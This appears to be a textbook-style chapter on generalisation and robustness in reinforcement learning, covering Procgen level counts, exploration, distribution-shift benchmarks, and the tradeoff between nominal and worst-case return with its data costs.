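Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a platform game they designed for the purpose. A character starts at the far left of a level and gets a reward only for reaching a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the episode. The researchers trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on a new level in every episode, for 256 million steps each. They tested all nine on unseen levels and repeated the experiment five times.

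The agents overfitted substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and the generalisation gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The agent with unlimited levels, which played about two million, did best in the test. If the other agents played a similar number of episodes, the one with 100 levels saw each about 20,000 times, and the one with 16,000 saw each about 125 times.

The Procgen suite extended the experiment to 16 games, including a new version of CoinRun. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, using the hard difficulty setting. With small sets, training returns were far above test returns in almost every game. The two converged as the sets grew, but in some games this took as many as 10,000 levels.

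In many games, the training return also rose with the number of levels once the set was large enough. This is unusual, because in supervised learning a larger training set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think the easier levels in a large set teach skills the agent needs for the harder ones. They also trained PPO on a single difficult level in each of eight games, where an agent acting at random almost never finds a reward. After 200 million steps, its average return on these levels was zero.

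Another experiment shows that training returns can be misleading. The agent played levels in a fixed order, moving to the next only after completing the current one. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order, its performance showed that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

The usual protocols train agents on 200 easy or 500 hard levels, because training on many set sizes takes a lot of compute. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 because generalisation begins to appear near that size. A good score shows that a method works well with few training levels. LEEP's gains in Maze and Heist, for example, came from agents trained on 200 levels, and might shrink if the agents were trained on 10,000.

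The number of levels an agent needs also depends on how it learns. In CoinRun, a deeper network did better in tests for every number of training levels. In Procgen, making the network four times as wide, which gives it about 16 times as many parameters, improved generalisation from 500 levels. With 500 CoinRun levels, several standard remedies for overfitting helped, including penalising large weights and covering random parts of the image with coloured rectangles. Making the agent act more randomly during training helped more than any of these, although the more random agents also trained for twice as many steps as most of the others.

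More levels are not always better when training time is limited, as PLR's success with only 6,000 mazes showed.

### How many levels theory requires

A simple calculation gives a number of levels that is always sufficient. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the $n$ training levels are independent draws from the test distribution. For a single policy chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference between its average return on the training levels and its average over the whole distribution. But training chooses the policy after seeing the levels, so the limit has to hold for every policy that training could produce. If there are $N$ of these, all their differences are at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

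$$n\ge\frac{\ln N+\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, one policy requires 185 levels. If training can produce any policy that a 1,000-bit program describes, the number rises to about 35,000. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, it is more than a billion.

In many Procgen games, agents closed the gap with at most about 10,000 levels, so the last figure is far too pessimistic. The formula is pessimistic because it allows for a training algorithm that picks the most overfitted network possible, while real algorithms tend to find networks that generalise better. A useful figure requires an assumption about which policies training is likely to produce, as with the PAC-Bayes bound for learned environment distributions.

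The formula also does not account for whether training finds a good policy. Suppose each level has ten doors, one of which hides a prize of 1. Each level also has a keypad, and entering the correct 20-digit binary code opens a hatch to the same prize. The winning door differs between levels, but the code is always the same. In each episode, the agent can try one door or one code.

Each level is easy on its own because the agent finds the right door within ten episodes. In a new level, an agent that has learned only about doors succeeds one time in ten, while the code would work every time. Finding the code takes about half a million attempts on average, and a 50-digit code would take about 560 trillion. Extra levels don't help the agent find the code, because a wrong code is equally uninformative in all of them.

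In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (2021), Malik, Li and Ravikumar proved that in the worst case no algorithm can efficiently find a policy that works well in all of a set of environments, even if the environments have very similar transitions and rewards, share an optimal policy, and are each easy to solve. They also give a stronger similarity condition under which efficient learning is possible. The difficulty is the amount of interaction the agent needs, so generating more environments will not alone remove it.

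A training set can also miss rare features entirely. If a type of obstacle appears in 1% of levels, a set of 200 has a 13% chance of not including it, and a set of 500 has a 0.7% chance. For an obstacle in one level out of 1,000, the chances are 82% and 61%. Missing one obstacle that rare lowers average return by at most 0.001, so such omissions could hardly explain the large gaps in Procgen unless there were many of them. They matter much more to a designer who cares about the worst case.

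### Exploring more of each level

Two agents trained on the same levels can learn from very different situations. An agent that has found a good route mostly practises that route and learns little about the rest of the level.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether more exploration improves generalisation. Their environment was a small four-room grid in which the agent's position and direction, the goal and the doorways could vary. They trained DQN agents on 40 starting situations for 500,000 steps. Each agent began by acting at random and gradually switched to its learned policy, either over the first 50,000 steps or over all 500,000. Every agent kept all its experience in memory and trained on random samples from it.

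The first test set kept the doorways and goal from a training situation but started the agent somewhere else. These starts are reachable, meaning the agent could have got there during training by taking the right actions. The second test set arranged the doorways in a pattern that never appeared in training. These starts are unreachable because no action can move a doorway.

Longer exploration hardly affected the training return but improved the returns on both test sets. It should help with the reachable starts, because an agent that acts optimally in every state it could reach during training also acts optimally when a test starts in one of those states. Arguably, this agent doesn't generalise at all, because it has already learned what to do in all of those states. The argument doesn't guarantee any improvement for the unreachable starts, where the gain has to come from how the network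 responds to unfamiliar doorways.

To find the source of that improvement within the network, Weltevrede and colleagues froze its earlier layers and retrained the rest on a narrow set of experience from good routes. The network quickly recovered its test performance, and agents that had explored more still did better. This suggests that exploration had given the early layers a more useful description of the grid.

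A later paper, *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024), offers an explanation using a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the centre. Each of the four training tasks has its own background colour and starts at the end of a different arm. On the best routes, the colour alone determines the right action. An agent that starts in the northern arm on a blue background, for example, can learn to go down whenever it sees blue. If it also visits the other arms against the same background, this rule fails, and the agent has to learn to choose actions based on its position instead. It is then more likely to cope with a colour it has never seen.

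Explore-Go begins each episode with a random number of exploratory steps that ignore the reward. The agent then starts the task from wherever it ends up, and PPO trains only on the rest of the episode. On the cross, ordinary PPO learned the training tasks almost perfectly but did not reliably reach the goal against new colours. Explore-Go learned more slowly, ended with a similar training return and did significantly better in the test.

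The results on Procgen were much weaker. With 200 training levels, Explore-Go showed no clear difference from PPO in 11 of the 16 games. It may have been slightly worse in Chaser and Ninja, and better in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot. In the last three games, other objects move by themselves, so an agent can meet varied situations without going far. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploration agent, which sought unfamiliar images, rarely reached interesting new states in the other games. The exploratory steps also counted towards the training budget, which left less experience for PPO to learn from.

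Better exploration helps an agent discard a misleading pattern only if the pattern fails somewhere in the training levels. In the maze where the cheese is always in the top left corner, the mouse can visit every square and still find that going to the corner works. In such cases, the designer has to change the levels.

### How rankings change with the kind of shift

All the test levels so far came from the same generator as the training levels. A designer may also want to know what happens when a sensor becomes noisy or a motor weakens. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for such questions, with more than 60 tasks in robotics and control. The experimenter can disturb the agent's observations, its actions or the environment itself. The disturbances can be random or adversarial and can occur at any frequency, either in both training and testing or only in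 testing.

One experiment used PPO to make a simulated cheetah run. The researchers trained it without disturbances and then added random noise to either its observations or its actions. Wibowo and colleagues tabulate the returns:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Noise in observations | Noise in actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5751 | 5751 |
| 0.10 | 901 | 3790 |
| 0.15 | 616 | 3072 |

The agent lost 84% of its return with the smaller observation noise (0.10) and 34% with the same amount of action noise. It may not be inherently more sensitive to observation noise, because 0.10 may be a large error for a sensor reading but a small one for an action.

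Noise during training can even help. Agents trained with noisy rewards averaged 6812 and 6351 in tests without noise, both higher than the original 5751. Gu and colleagues similarly found that PCRPO, a method for staying within safety limits, did better when they disturbed it during training. However, these are comparisons of averages, and the differences may partly reflect chance.

The benchmark also lets a language model act as the adversary. The model receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returns a false state for the agent to observe. In a task with a four-legged robot, this lowered PPO's return more than random noise within the same limits did. Attacks every 100 steps lowered the return more than attacks every 500. Testing with random noise therefore underestimates how badly an agent can perform within a given range of errors.

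RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, tests agents that learn from images. Wibowo and colleagues re-examined its results according to which part of the interaction changed. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of four learning methods on one set of tasks, in which a simulated hand manipulates objects, under the harder version of each change. The training figures are approximate, because Wibowo and colleagues read them off published curves.

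| Method | In training | New colours | Moving background | New camera position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGQN | 89 | 32 | 32 | 51 |
| PIE-G | 86 | 60 | 56 | 16 |
| SRM | 67 | 37 | 34 | 13 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 1.2 | 22 |

VRL3 had the highest success rate in training but almost always failed with new colours. PIE-G performed best with new colours and backgrounds, but SGQN was more than three times as successful as PIE-G when the camera moved. The best method therefore depended on which change was tested.

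Rankings of methods also change within a single component. In a driving simulator, agents were tested in new weather and on new road layouts, both of which Wibowo and colleagues assign to the starting states. A method called SVEA had a return of about 90 in training, 98 in slightly changed weather and 3.3 on new roads. In a different set of tasks, replacing the robot's arm with another model reduced every method's return by 75% to 84%, even for methods that had handled a new background fairly well.

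These experiments tested fixed policies. Wibowo and colleagues studied agents that keep learning, in the grid-world experiment whose five changes appear in the first section. The grid had 30 by 30 cells and ten obstacles. They trained DQN, PPO and A2C (another policy-gradient algorithm) for 250 episodes, then changed one component and continued training for 150 more. The table shows the average success rate in the last 50 episodes before the change and over the 150 episodes after each kind of change.

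| Component | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Starting states | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Observations | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Execution of the policy | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Transitions | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Rewards | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

DQN did best when the obstacles began to move, A2C when the starting positions changed, and PPO when the view shifted. PPO's success rate rose after the view shifted, but only because the agent was still improving, and it would have risen further without the change. Results varied a lot between the five runs in each condition, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

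The ranking of algorithms can also depend on the measure. Wibowo and colleagues combine average success, final success and speed of recovery into one score. When the execution of the policy changes, PPO has the highest combined score (0.78, compared with 0.76 for DQN), although DQN succeeded more often on average.

They also report the immediate effect of each change, before the agent can learn from it, but this number is much less informative. It compares the success rates just before and just after the change, each averaged over the preceding 50 episodes, so a single failure can lower the rate by at most 0.02. DQN's rate fell by exactly 0.02 when the starting positions changed, the largest drop this method can measure. The experiment is evidence about adaptation but provides little evidence about zero-shot generalisation.

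### Training language models on many generated tasks

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models on generated tasks, such as puzzles whose answers a program can check. The contextual MDP still applies if the context is the puzzle and its rules and tools, since these stay fixed within an episode. The prompt usually describes much of the context, so the model observes more of it than a walking robot observes of the friction under its feet.

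The number of contexts is harder to interpret. Ten thousand puzzles from one generator are like ten thousand levels of one Procgen game, while a new generator is more like a new game. Unseen puzzles from a familiar generator therefore test a narrower ability than puzzles from an unfamiliar one. The Procgen experiments above are evidence only about the narrower ability, because each agent was trained and tested on the same game.

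A held-out task may also be less new to a language model than it looks, because the model's pretraining text may contain similar puzzles. To measure the effect of a wider variety of tasks, an experimenter would have to start from the same model, keep the total amount of training fixed and vary only the number of task generators.

### What a claim of robustness has to specify

In the cheetah experiment, a PPO agent trained without noise had a return of 5751 in the original task. Its return was 901 when the experimenters added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to its observations, without training it further. Another researcher could repeat this test and get a different result, but the general claim that "PPO is not robust to noise" is too vague to check.

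The precise version states four things:

- the training distribution, including how many environments the agent had and whether the disturbance was among them;
- the test distribution, including the size of the change;
- the component that changed;
- whether the agent could adapt, and for how long.

Leaving out any of these details can reverse a conclusion. If the number of training levels isn't reported, a good Procgen score could come from a better method or just from more levels. PIE-G is either the best or one of the worst methods for the simulated hand, depending on the component. An agent that takes 100 episodes to recover may be adequate for a website but useless for a car.

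Adaptation includes anything an agent with memory learns during the test. RL² can remember earlier episodes in the same maze, so its results are not comparable with those of an agent that gets a single episode.

Wibowo and colleagues classified the experiments in 11 papers on robustness and adaptation. All 11 changed the starting states, the transitions or the rewards, and none changed the observation mechanism or the execution of the policy. They meant the selection as an illustration, so other papers may well change those two.

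## What robustness costs in the nominal environment

A policy that performs well on icy roads may earn a lower return on dry ones. A designer who expects dry roads, and so treats them as the nominal environment, can measure this tradeoff by computing each policy's nominal return and its lowest return over the uncertainty set. A policy is on the Pareto frontier if no other policy does better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

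### The frontier in the road example

If the dry road is the nominal environment, the long road has a nominal return of 6 and a worst-case return of 6, probing has 9 and 5, and the short road has 10 and 0. All three are on the frontier. Switching from the long road to probing raises the nominal return by 3 and lowers the worst-case return by 1, while switching from probing to the short road raises the nominal return by only 1 and lowers the worst-case return by 5.

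To choose between them, the designer can give the nominal return a weight of $\lambda$ and the worst-case return the rest. If $\hat P$ is the nominal model, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\lambda\,R(\pi,\hat P)+(1-\lambda)\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P).$$

The long road scores 6 for every $\lambda$, probing scores $5+4\lambda$, and the short road scores $10\lambda$. The driver therefore takes the long road when $\lambda$ is below 0.25, probes when it is between 0.25 and 5/6, and takes the short road above that.

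These thresholds correspond to ice on 75% and 17% of mornings, the same limits as when the driver maximised the average return. They match because no policy here returns less on a dry road than on an icy one, so $\lambda$ acts as the probability of a dry road. In larger problems, different policies can have different worst models. The nominal model then has probability $\lambda$, and an adversary chooses the model for the remaining $1-\lambda$.

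If the car has no probe, the frontier is a straight line from (6, 6) to (10, 0), because taking the short road with probability $q$ and the long one otherwise returns $6+4q$ if dry and $6-6q$ if icy. A nominal return of 9 then comes with a worst case of 1.5, whereas probing guarantees 5. The driver switches directly from the long road to the short one at $\lambda=0.6$. A driver who can probe but forgets the result faces the same line, so some of the nominal return that seems lost to robustness may be lost to having no memory.

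A designer who optimises only the worst case can also lose nominal return without improving the worst case. Grand-Clément considers a finite list of models and proves that at least one policy with the best worst-case return is on the frontier, but others may not be. In the three-state example, action $a_1$ leads to the good state with probability $p$ and $a_2$ with probability $1-p$. Suppose $p$ is either 0.5 or 0.8, with 0.8 the nominal value. With $\gamma=0.9$, always choosing $a_1$ returns 2.37 or 3.79, while tossing a coin between the actions returns 2.37 in both cases. The two policies have the same worst case, so a robust planner could pick the coin toss and give up 1.42 in the nominal environment. Giving the nominal return any positive weight would make the planner prefer always choosing $a_1$ to the coin toss.

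### Computing the whole frontier

Choosing $\lambda$ is hard without knowing how much performance is lost at each value. *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2006) therefore computes the best policies for all values of $\lambda$ together. The method applies when the designer knows the transition probabilities and is unsure only of the rewards, which may vary independently in each state.

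In the simplest case, each reward may fall short of its estimate by up to a known amount. The planner can then subtract $1-\lambda$ times that amount from each estimated reward and solve the result as an ordinary MDP. Suppose one action has an estimated reward of 10 that could be 6 lower, and another has an estimated reward of 8 that could be 1 lower. Their adjusted rewards are $4+6\lambda$ and $7+\lambda$, so the riskier action is better when $\lambda$ is above 0.6.

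For more general sets of rewards, Xu and Mannor describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The nominal return is a linear function of these frequencies. The worst-case return is the minimum of many linear functions, which linear programming can also handle if the possible rewards in each state form a region with flat faces. The result is a linear program in which $\lambda$ affects only the objective. The set of feasible solutions is the same for every $\lambda$, and for each $\lambda$ some corner of this set is optimal. The algorithm, called parametric linear programming, moves from corner to corner:

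1. Find the best policy for $\lambda=0$, which maximises the worst-case return. If several policies tie, take the one with the highest nominal return.
2. Among the neighbouring corners with a higher nominal return, move to the one that gains the most nominal return per unit of worst-case return lost.
3. Record the new policy and repeat until no neighbour has a higher nominal return.

The number of corners the algorithm visits can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, though Xu and Mannor report that the algorithm works well in practice. Policies may randomise, so every policy on the frontier is optimal for some $\lambda$, and the algorithm doesn't miss any compromise between nominal and worst-case return.

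Xu and Mannor applied their method to a machine whose running costs rise and become more uncertain as it wears out. In each period, the owner either replaces the machine or keeps it running. The policy with the lowest nominal cost had a nominal cost of about 16.8 and a worst-case cost of about 29.3. The most robust policy raised the nominal cost to about 18.8 and lowered the worst-case cost to about 25.7. When they drew the running costs at random, policies close to the nominal one had the lowest average cost, while more robust policies did better on measures that penalise large costs heavily.

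### Why uncertain transitions are harder

When the transition probabilities are uncertain too, the best compromise may require memory. Xu and Mannor show this with a small example in which the agent first goes left or right with equal probability. On the left, it gets a reward of 10 under the nominal model but reaches a junction under the worst one. On the right, it always reaches the junction. There, a cautious action gives a reward of 5, while a risky one gives 8 under the nominal model and 4 under the worst one.

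| Action at the junction | Nominal return | Worst-case return | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| Always risky | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Cautious if coming from the left, otherwise risky | 9 | 4.5 | 6.75 |

With $\lambda=0.5$, the policy in the last row is best, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers how it reached the junction. An agent that arrives from the left knows that the nominal model is wrong, because under that model it could not have reached the junction from the left. It should therefore consider only the worst case. An agent that arrives from the right has learned nothing, so it should still consider both models.

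The weights thus behave like a belief over two models, which the agent should update as it goes. Uncertain rewards do not have this effect in Xu and Mannor's setting. They leave the probability of each route the same in the nominal and the worst case, so the agent's route gives no information about which case applies.

The worst model depends on the policy, so the planner has to find both together. If the worst model were always the same, the planner could treat the problem as a contextual MDP with two hidden contexts and plan with beliefs. Xu and Mannor conclude that the problem may in general be intractable. Their example proves that memory can be necessary, but not that every algorithm must be slow.

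### When robustness is nearly free

If the uncertainty set contains the nominal model, the most robust policy returns less in the nominal environment than the nominal policy (the best policy for the nominal model) by at most the amount the nominal policy could lose in the worst case. This is because the robust policy's return in the nominal environment is at least its own worst-case return, which is at least the nominal policy's worst-case return. In the road example, the long road returns 4 less than the short road in the nominal environment, and the short road could lose 10 in the worst case.

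The loss in nominal return is therefore small when the uncertainty set is small. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.9$, and an adversary may move 0.001 of the probability at each step. No state is worth more than 10, so a single step can lower the return by at most $0.9\times0.001\times10=0.009$. The discounted losses over all steps add up to at most 0.09, from a return that can be as high as 10.

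Robustness can also sacrifice little nominal return when the nominal policy is highly vulnerable to changes in the environment. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (Li, Lan and Zhao, 2022) gives an example with two choices at the start. Going right gives an immediate reward of 1. Going left leads down a long corridor to a reward worth $1+\varepsilon$ after discounting. The nominal policy goes left, which gains it only $\varepsilon$ more than going right.

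Suppose that each step along the corridor succeeds with probability $p$ instead of 1, and that a single failure ends the walk with no reward. If the corridor requires 100 such steps, going left is worth $(1+\varepsilon)p^{100}$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $p=0.99$, this is 0.37, while going right is still worth 1. By going right, the agent gives up 0.01 in the nominal environment and avoids a loss of 0.63 in this one. Even choosing a direction at random, which has an expected return of 0.68, would be better than going left.

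The nominal policy is fragile because it earns all its reward at the end of a long chain of steps. Li and colleagues point out that such sparse rewards are common and suspect that they contribute to the poor robustness of reinforcement learning more widely. In problems like this, a designer may find a much safer policy just by examining several policies with nearly equal nominal returns.

### Measured losses in two small problems

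Goyal and Grand-Clement measured exactly how much robustness lowers reward in the nominal environment, using two problems small enough to solve. In one, the decision is when to repair a machine, and in the other, a doctor chooses the dose of a drug, with lower rewards for larger doses because they are more invasive. Each transition probability could differ from its estimate by at most $\tau$, and the total change was also limited. They compared an s-rectangular set, in which an adversary chooses the transitions separately for each state, with their factor model, in which a few shared factors determine all the transitions.

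The nominal policy's return is scaled to 100. Each cell below shows how much nominal return the robust policy lost compared with the nominal policy, then how much worst-case return it gained.

| Problem and uncertainty set | $\tau=0.05$ | $\tau=0.07$ | $\tau=0.09$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, s-rectangular | 0.72 lost, 0.16 gained | 1.47 lost, 0.53 gained | 2.19 lost, 1.16 gained |
| Machine, factor model | None | None | None |
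| Treatment, s-rectangular | 8.52 lost, 6.34 gained | 8.65 lost, 7.02 gained | 10.44 lost, 7.18 gained |
| Treatment, factor model | None | 7.08 lost, 0.55 gained | 7.08 lost, 0.93 gained |

For the machine, the nominal policy was already the most robust one under the factor model, so robustness required no loss of nominal return. For the treatment with $\tau=0.07$, the robust policy for the factor model lost 7.08 in nominal return and gained 0.55 in the worst case. A designer who weighed the two returns would prefer this policy to the nominal one only if the nominal return had a weight below about 7%. Maximising the worst case gives the nominal return no weight, so even the smallest worst-case gain justifies any loss in nominal return.

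The treatment problem is far more sensitive to errors in the model than the machine problem. With $\tau=0.05$, the nominal policy's worst-case return was still above 90 for the machine under both sets, but only 46 or 50 for the treatment. One likely reason is that a machine can be repaired, whereas a patient who dies gives no further reward. The treatment problem also has a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.8, so later rewards count for more.

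Protection against the worst model did not help against typical errors. Goyal and Grand-Clement drew 10,000 models at random from those within $\tau$ of the estimates. For the treatment with $\tau=0.05$, the s-rectangular policy averaged 74.5. The factor-model policy, whose nominal and worst-case returns were identical to the nominal policy's, averaged 82.1. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of linking the states, because the two uncertainty sets also limit the total change in different ways.

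### Evidence from deep reinforcement learning

In deep reinforcement learning, no one can compute the frontier, and the evidence on whether robust training lowers nominal performance is mixed. Pinto and colleagues claimed in 2017 that agents trained with RARL, in which an adversary pushes a simulated body, did better than ordinary agents even in tests without the adversary. Tessler and colleagues made a similar claim in 2019 for an adversary that interferes with the agent's actions. But Herremans and colleagues describe lower performance and instability as typical problems of adversarial training.

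Experiments from 2025 and 2026 also gave conflicting results. In the Robust Gymnasium benchmark, noisy rewards during training raised the cheetah's noise-free return. Randomised training made little difference to the bicycle robot in simulation, while even narrow randomisation lowered the return on Rizvi and Tomar's pendulum once they had real data.

By definition, no policy can earn a higher return in the nominal environment than the nominal optimum. If adversarial training produces a better policy there than ordinary training does, ordinary training must have stopped short of the optimum. The adversary may have helped by forcing the agent into situations it would not otherwise have explored. To test this, an experimenter could give the ordinarily trained agent equally varied experience and the same amount of training, then check whether adversarial training's advantage remains.

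A decrease in nominal return is also ambiguous, because adversarial training may have failed to find a good policy. If another policy has both higher nominal and higher worst-case return, the trained policy is not on the frontier. Longer training and repeated runs can show whether the loss is permanent.

An unnecessarily large uncertainty set can also lower the nominal return. In the three-state example, suppose the set contains every $p$ between 0.3 and 0.8. The most robust memoryless policy chooses its action by tossing a coin, and its nominal and worst-case returns are both 2.37. If the designer can rule out values below 0.5, always choosing $a_1$ has the same worst-case return and a nominal return of 3.79. Including the values between 0.3 and 0.5 therefore lowers the nominal return by 1.42.

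Lack of memory is another possible cause, and the experimenter can test for it by training the same agent with memory. The loss that remains after these checks is a true trade-off. A driver who doesn't know the state of the road can find out only by probing, which lowers the return, so better training cannot achieve both the return of 10 from the short road when it is dry and the guaranteed return of 5 from probing.

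### The cost in data

Robustness can also change how much data an agent needs. Shi and colleagues studied this in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), assuming that a simulator of the nominal environment can supply the same number of sampled next states for every state and action. From these samples, the agent has to find a policy whose worst-case return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, whichever state it starts in.

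Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, present the current bounds. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, ordinary learning takes a total number of samples of order

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an uncertainty set based on total variation with radius $\sigma$, the number is

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

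which is never higher. For a chi-square set, it is always enough to multiply the number for ordinary learning by

$$1+\frac{m}{1-\gamma},$$

where $m$ is the larger of $\sigma$ and its square root. The lower bound for chi-square sets, below which every method fails on some problem, has $\sigma$ in place of $m$. The table shows these numbers for $\gamma=0.99$ as multiples of the number for ordinary learning. The same radius does not mean the same amount of uncertainty for the two kinds of set.

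| Radius $\sigma$ | Total variation | Chi-square, lower bound | Chi-square, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 11 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 51 | 72 |

A total-variation set can make learning easier because it makes the distant future less important. If an adversary can send the agent to the worst state with probability $\sigma$ at every step, the agent's current action has less influence on where it ends up much later. For rewards between 0 and 1, the difference in value between the best and worst states is then at most $1/(1-\gamma(1-\sigma))$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.1$, this is about 9, compared with 100 without the adversary. With a smaller range of values, errors in the estimated probabilities cause smaller errors in the estimated values, so the agent needs less data. But it needs less data only because it is solving an easier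 problem, and its policy may still perform poorly in the nominal environment.

A chi-square set can amplify small estimation errors. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 with probability 0.001 and otherwise to a state worth 10. With 500 samples, there is a 61% chance that the bad state never appears, and the agent then estimates its probability as zero. In ordinary learning, this overstates the action's value by only 0.01. With a chi-square radius of 0.111, the adversary can raise the true probability of the bad state to about 0.0115, so the true worst-case value is 9.885. If the estimated probability is zero, however, the adversary cannot raise it, and the agent computes a value of 10. The error is then 0.115, more than ten times as large. With total variation, the penalty doesn't depend on the estimated probability in this way, and the error stays at 0.01.

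The upper bound for chi-square sets has improved. An earlier version, which *ORVIT* (2025) cites, was proportional to $(1+\sigma)/(1-\gamma)^4$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.0001$, that is 100 times the number for ordinary learning, even though such a small set hardly changes the problem. The bound in the table is only twice the number for ordinary learning. For radii between $(1-\gamma)^2$ and 1, the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of up to about $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, which is 10 when $\gamma=0.99$. *ORVIT* also shows that an agent that has to collect its data by acting, without a simulator, can achieve a similar dependence on the radius.

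Less is known about KL sets. For learning from a fixed set of logged data, *ORVIT* cites an upper bound that contains $e^H/\sigma^2$ for episodes of $H$ steps. The factor $e^H$ is about 22,000 for 10 steps and 485 million for 20. The bound also grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks. It must be far too high for small sets, because the problem becomes an ordinary MDP as $\sigma$ approaches zero.

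### Choosing a point on the frontier

If the designer can compute the frontier, a limit on one of the two returns is often easier to justify than a value of $\lambda$. Suppose the driver may give up at most 20% of the best nominal return of 10. The best policy then takes the long road one third of the time and probes otherwise, for a nominal return of 8 and a worst case of 5.33. Alternatively, the designer can set a target of 4 for the worst case. The driver can meet it by probing 80% of the time and taking the short road otherwise, for a nominal return of 9.2. This guarantee applies to the average over the driver's random choices, so the return is still 0 on an icy morning when the driver chooses the short road.

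For larger problems, designers usually try several radii and compare the resulting policies. They should test all the policies on the same disturbances, because the worst case over a small set is not comparable with the worst case over a large one. *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* reports a 2026 comparison of this kind for a placement problem, with 50 adversarial scenarios for every radius. Radii from 0.05 to 0.2 made no measurable difference. A radius of 0.8 raised the worst-case score from 0.261 to 0.309 but lowered placement quality by 10.7%.

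The worst-case score at a radius of 0.4 was 0.271, so this radius achieves only about a fifth of the gain for about a fifth of the nominal loss. The paper recommends it on the grounds that it achieves most of the gain for a loss of 2.1%. By these numbers, though, the gain per unit of loss is nearly the same over both halves of the range, so 0.4 is not an especially good tradeoff.

Instead of a fixed radius, the designer can let the adversary choose any distribution but charge it for moving away from the nominal one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this approach, which economists call variational preferences. If the charge is $\theta$ times the KL divergence, a policy with random return $G$ under the nominal distribution scores

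$$-\theta\ln\mathbb E\bigl[e^{-G/\theta}\bigr].$$

If the nominal distribution now has ice on 30% of mornings, then with $\theta=1$ probing scores 6.16 and the long road scores 6, so the driver probes. With $\theta=0.5$, the adversary is penalised less for moving probability, and probing scores 5.60, so the driver takes the long road. According to the survey, the strength of an entropy bonus sets a radius of robustness, so adjusting the bonus to improve exploration also changes the degree of robustness.

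The method of Herremans and colleagues adds the adversary only after training, so the designer can also postpone the choice until the real conditions are clearer. The agent then has to plan at every step, which takes computing time.

An agent that adapts can sometimes avoid most of the trade-off. Suppose the road stays either dry or icy for 20 trips, and the driver probes it once and remembers the result. The total return is 199 if the road is dry and 119 if it is icy, compared with 200 and 120 for a driver who knew the condition from the start. Robustness then lowers the nominal return by 0.5%. If the condition can change before every trip, the driver has to probe each time, and the loss rises to 10%.
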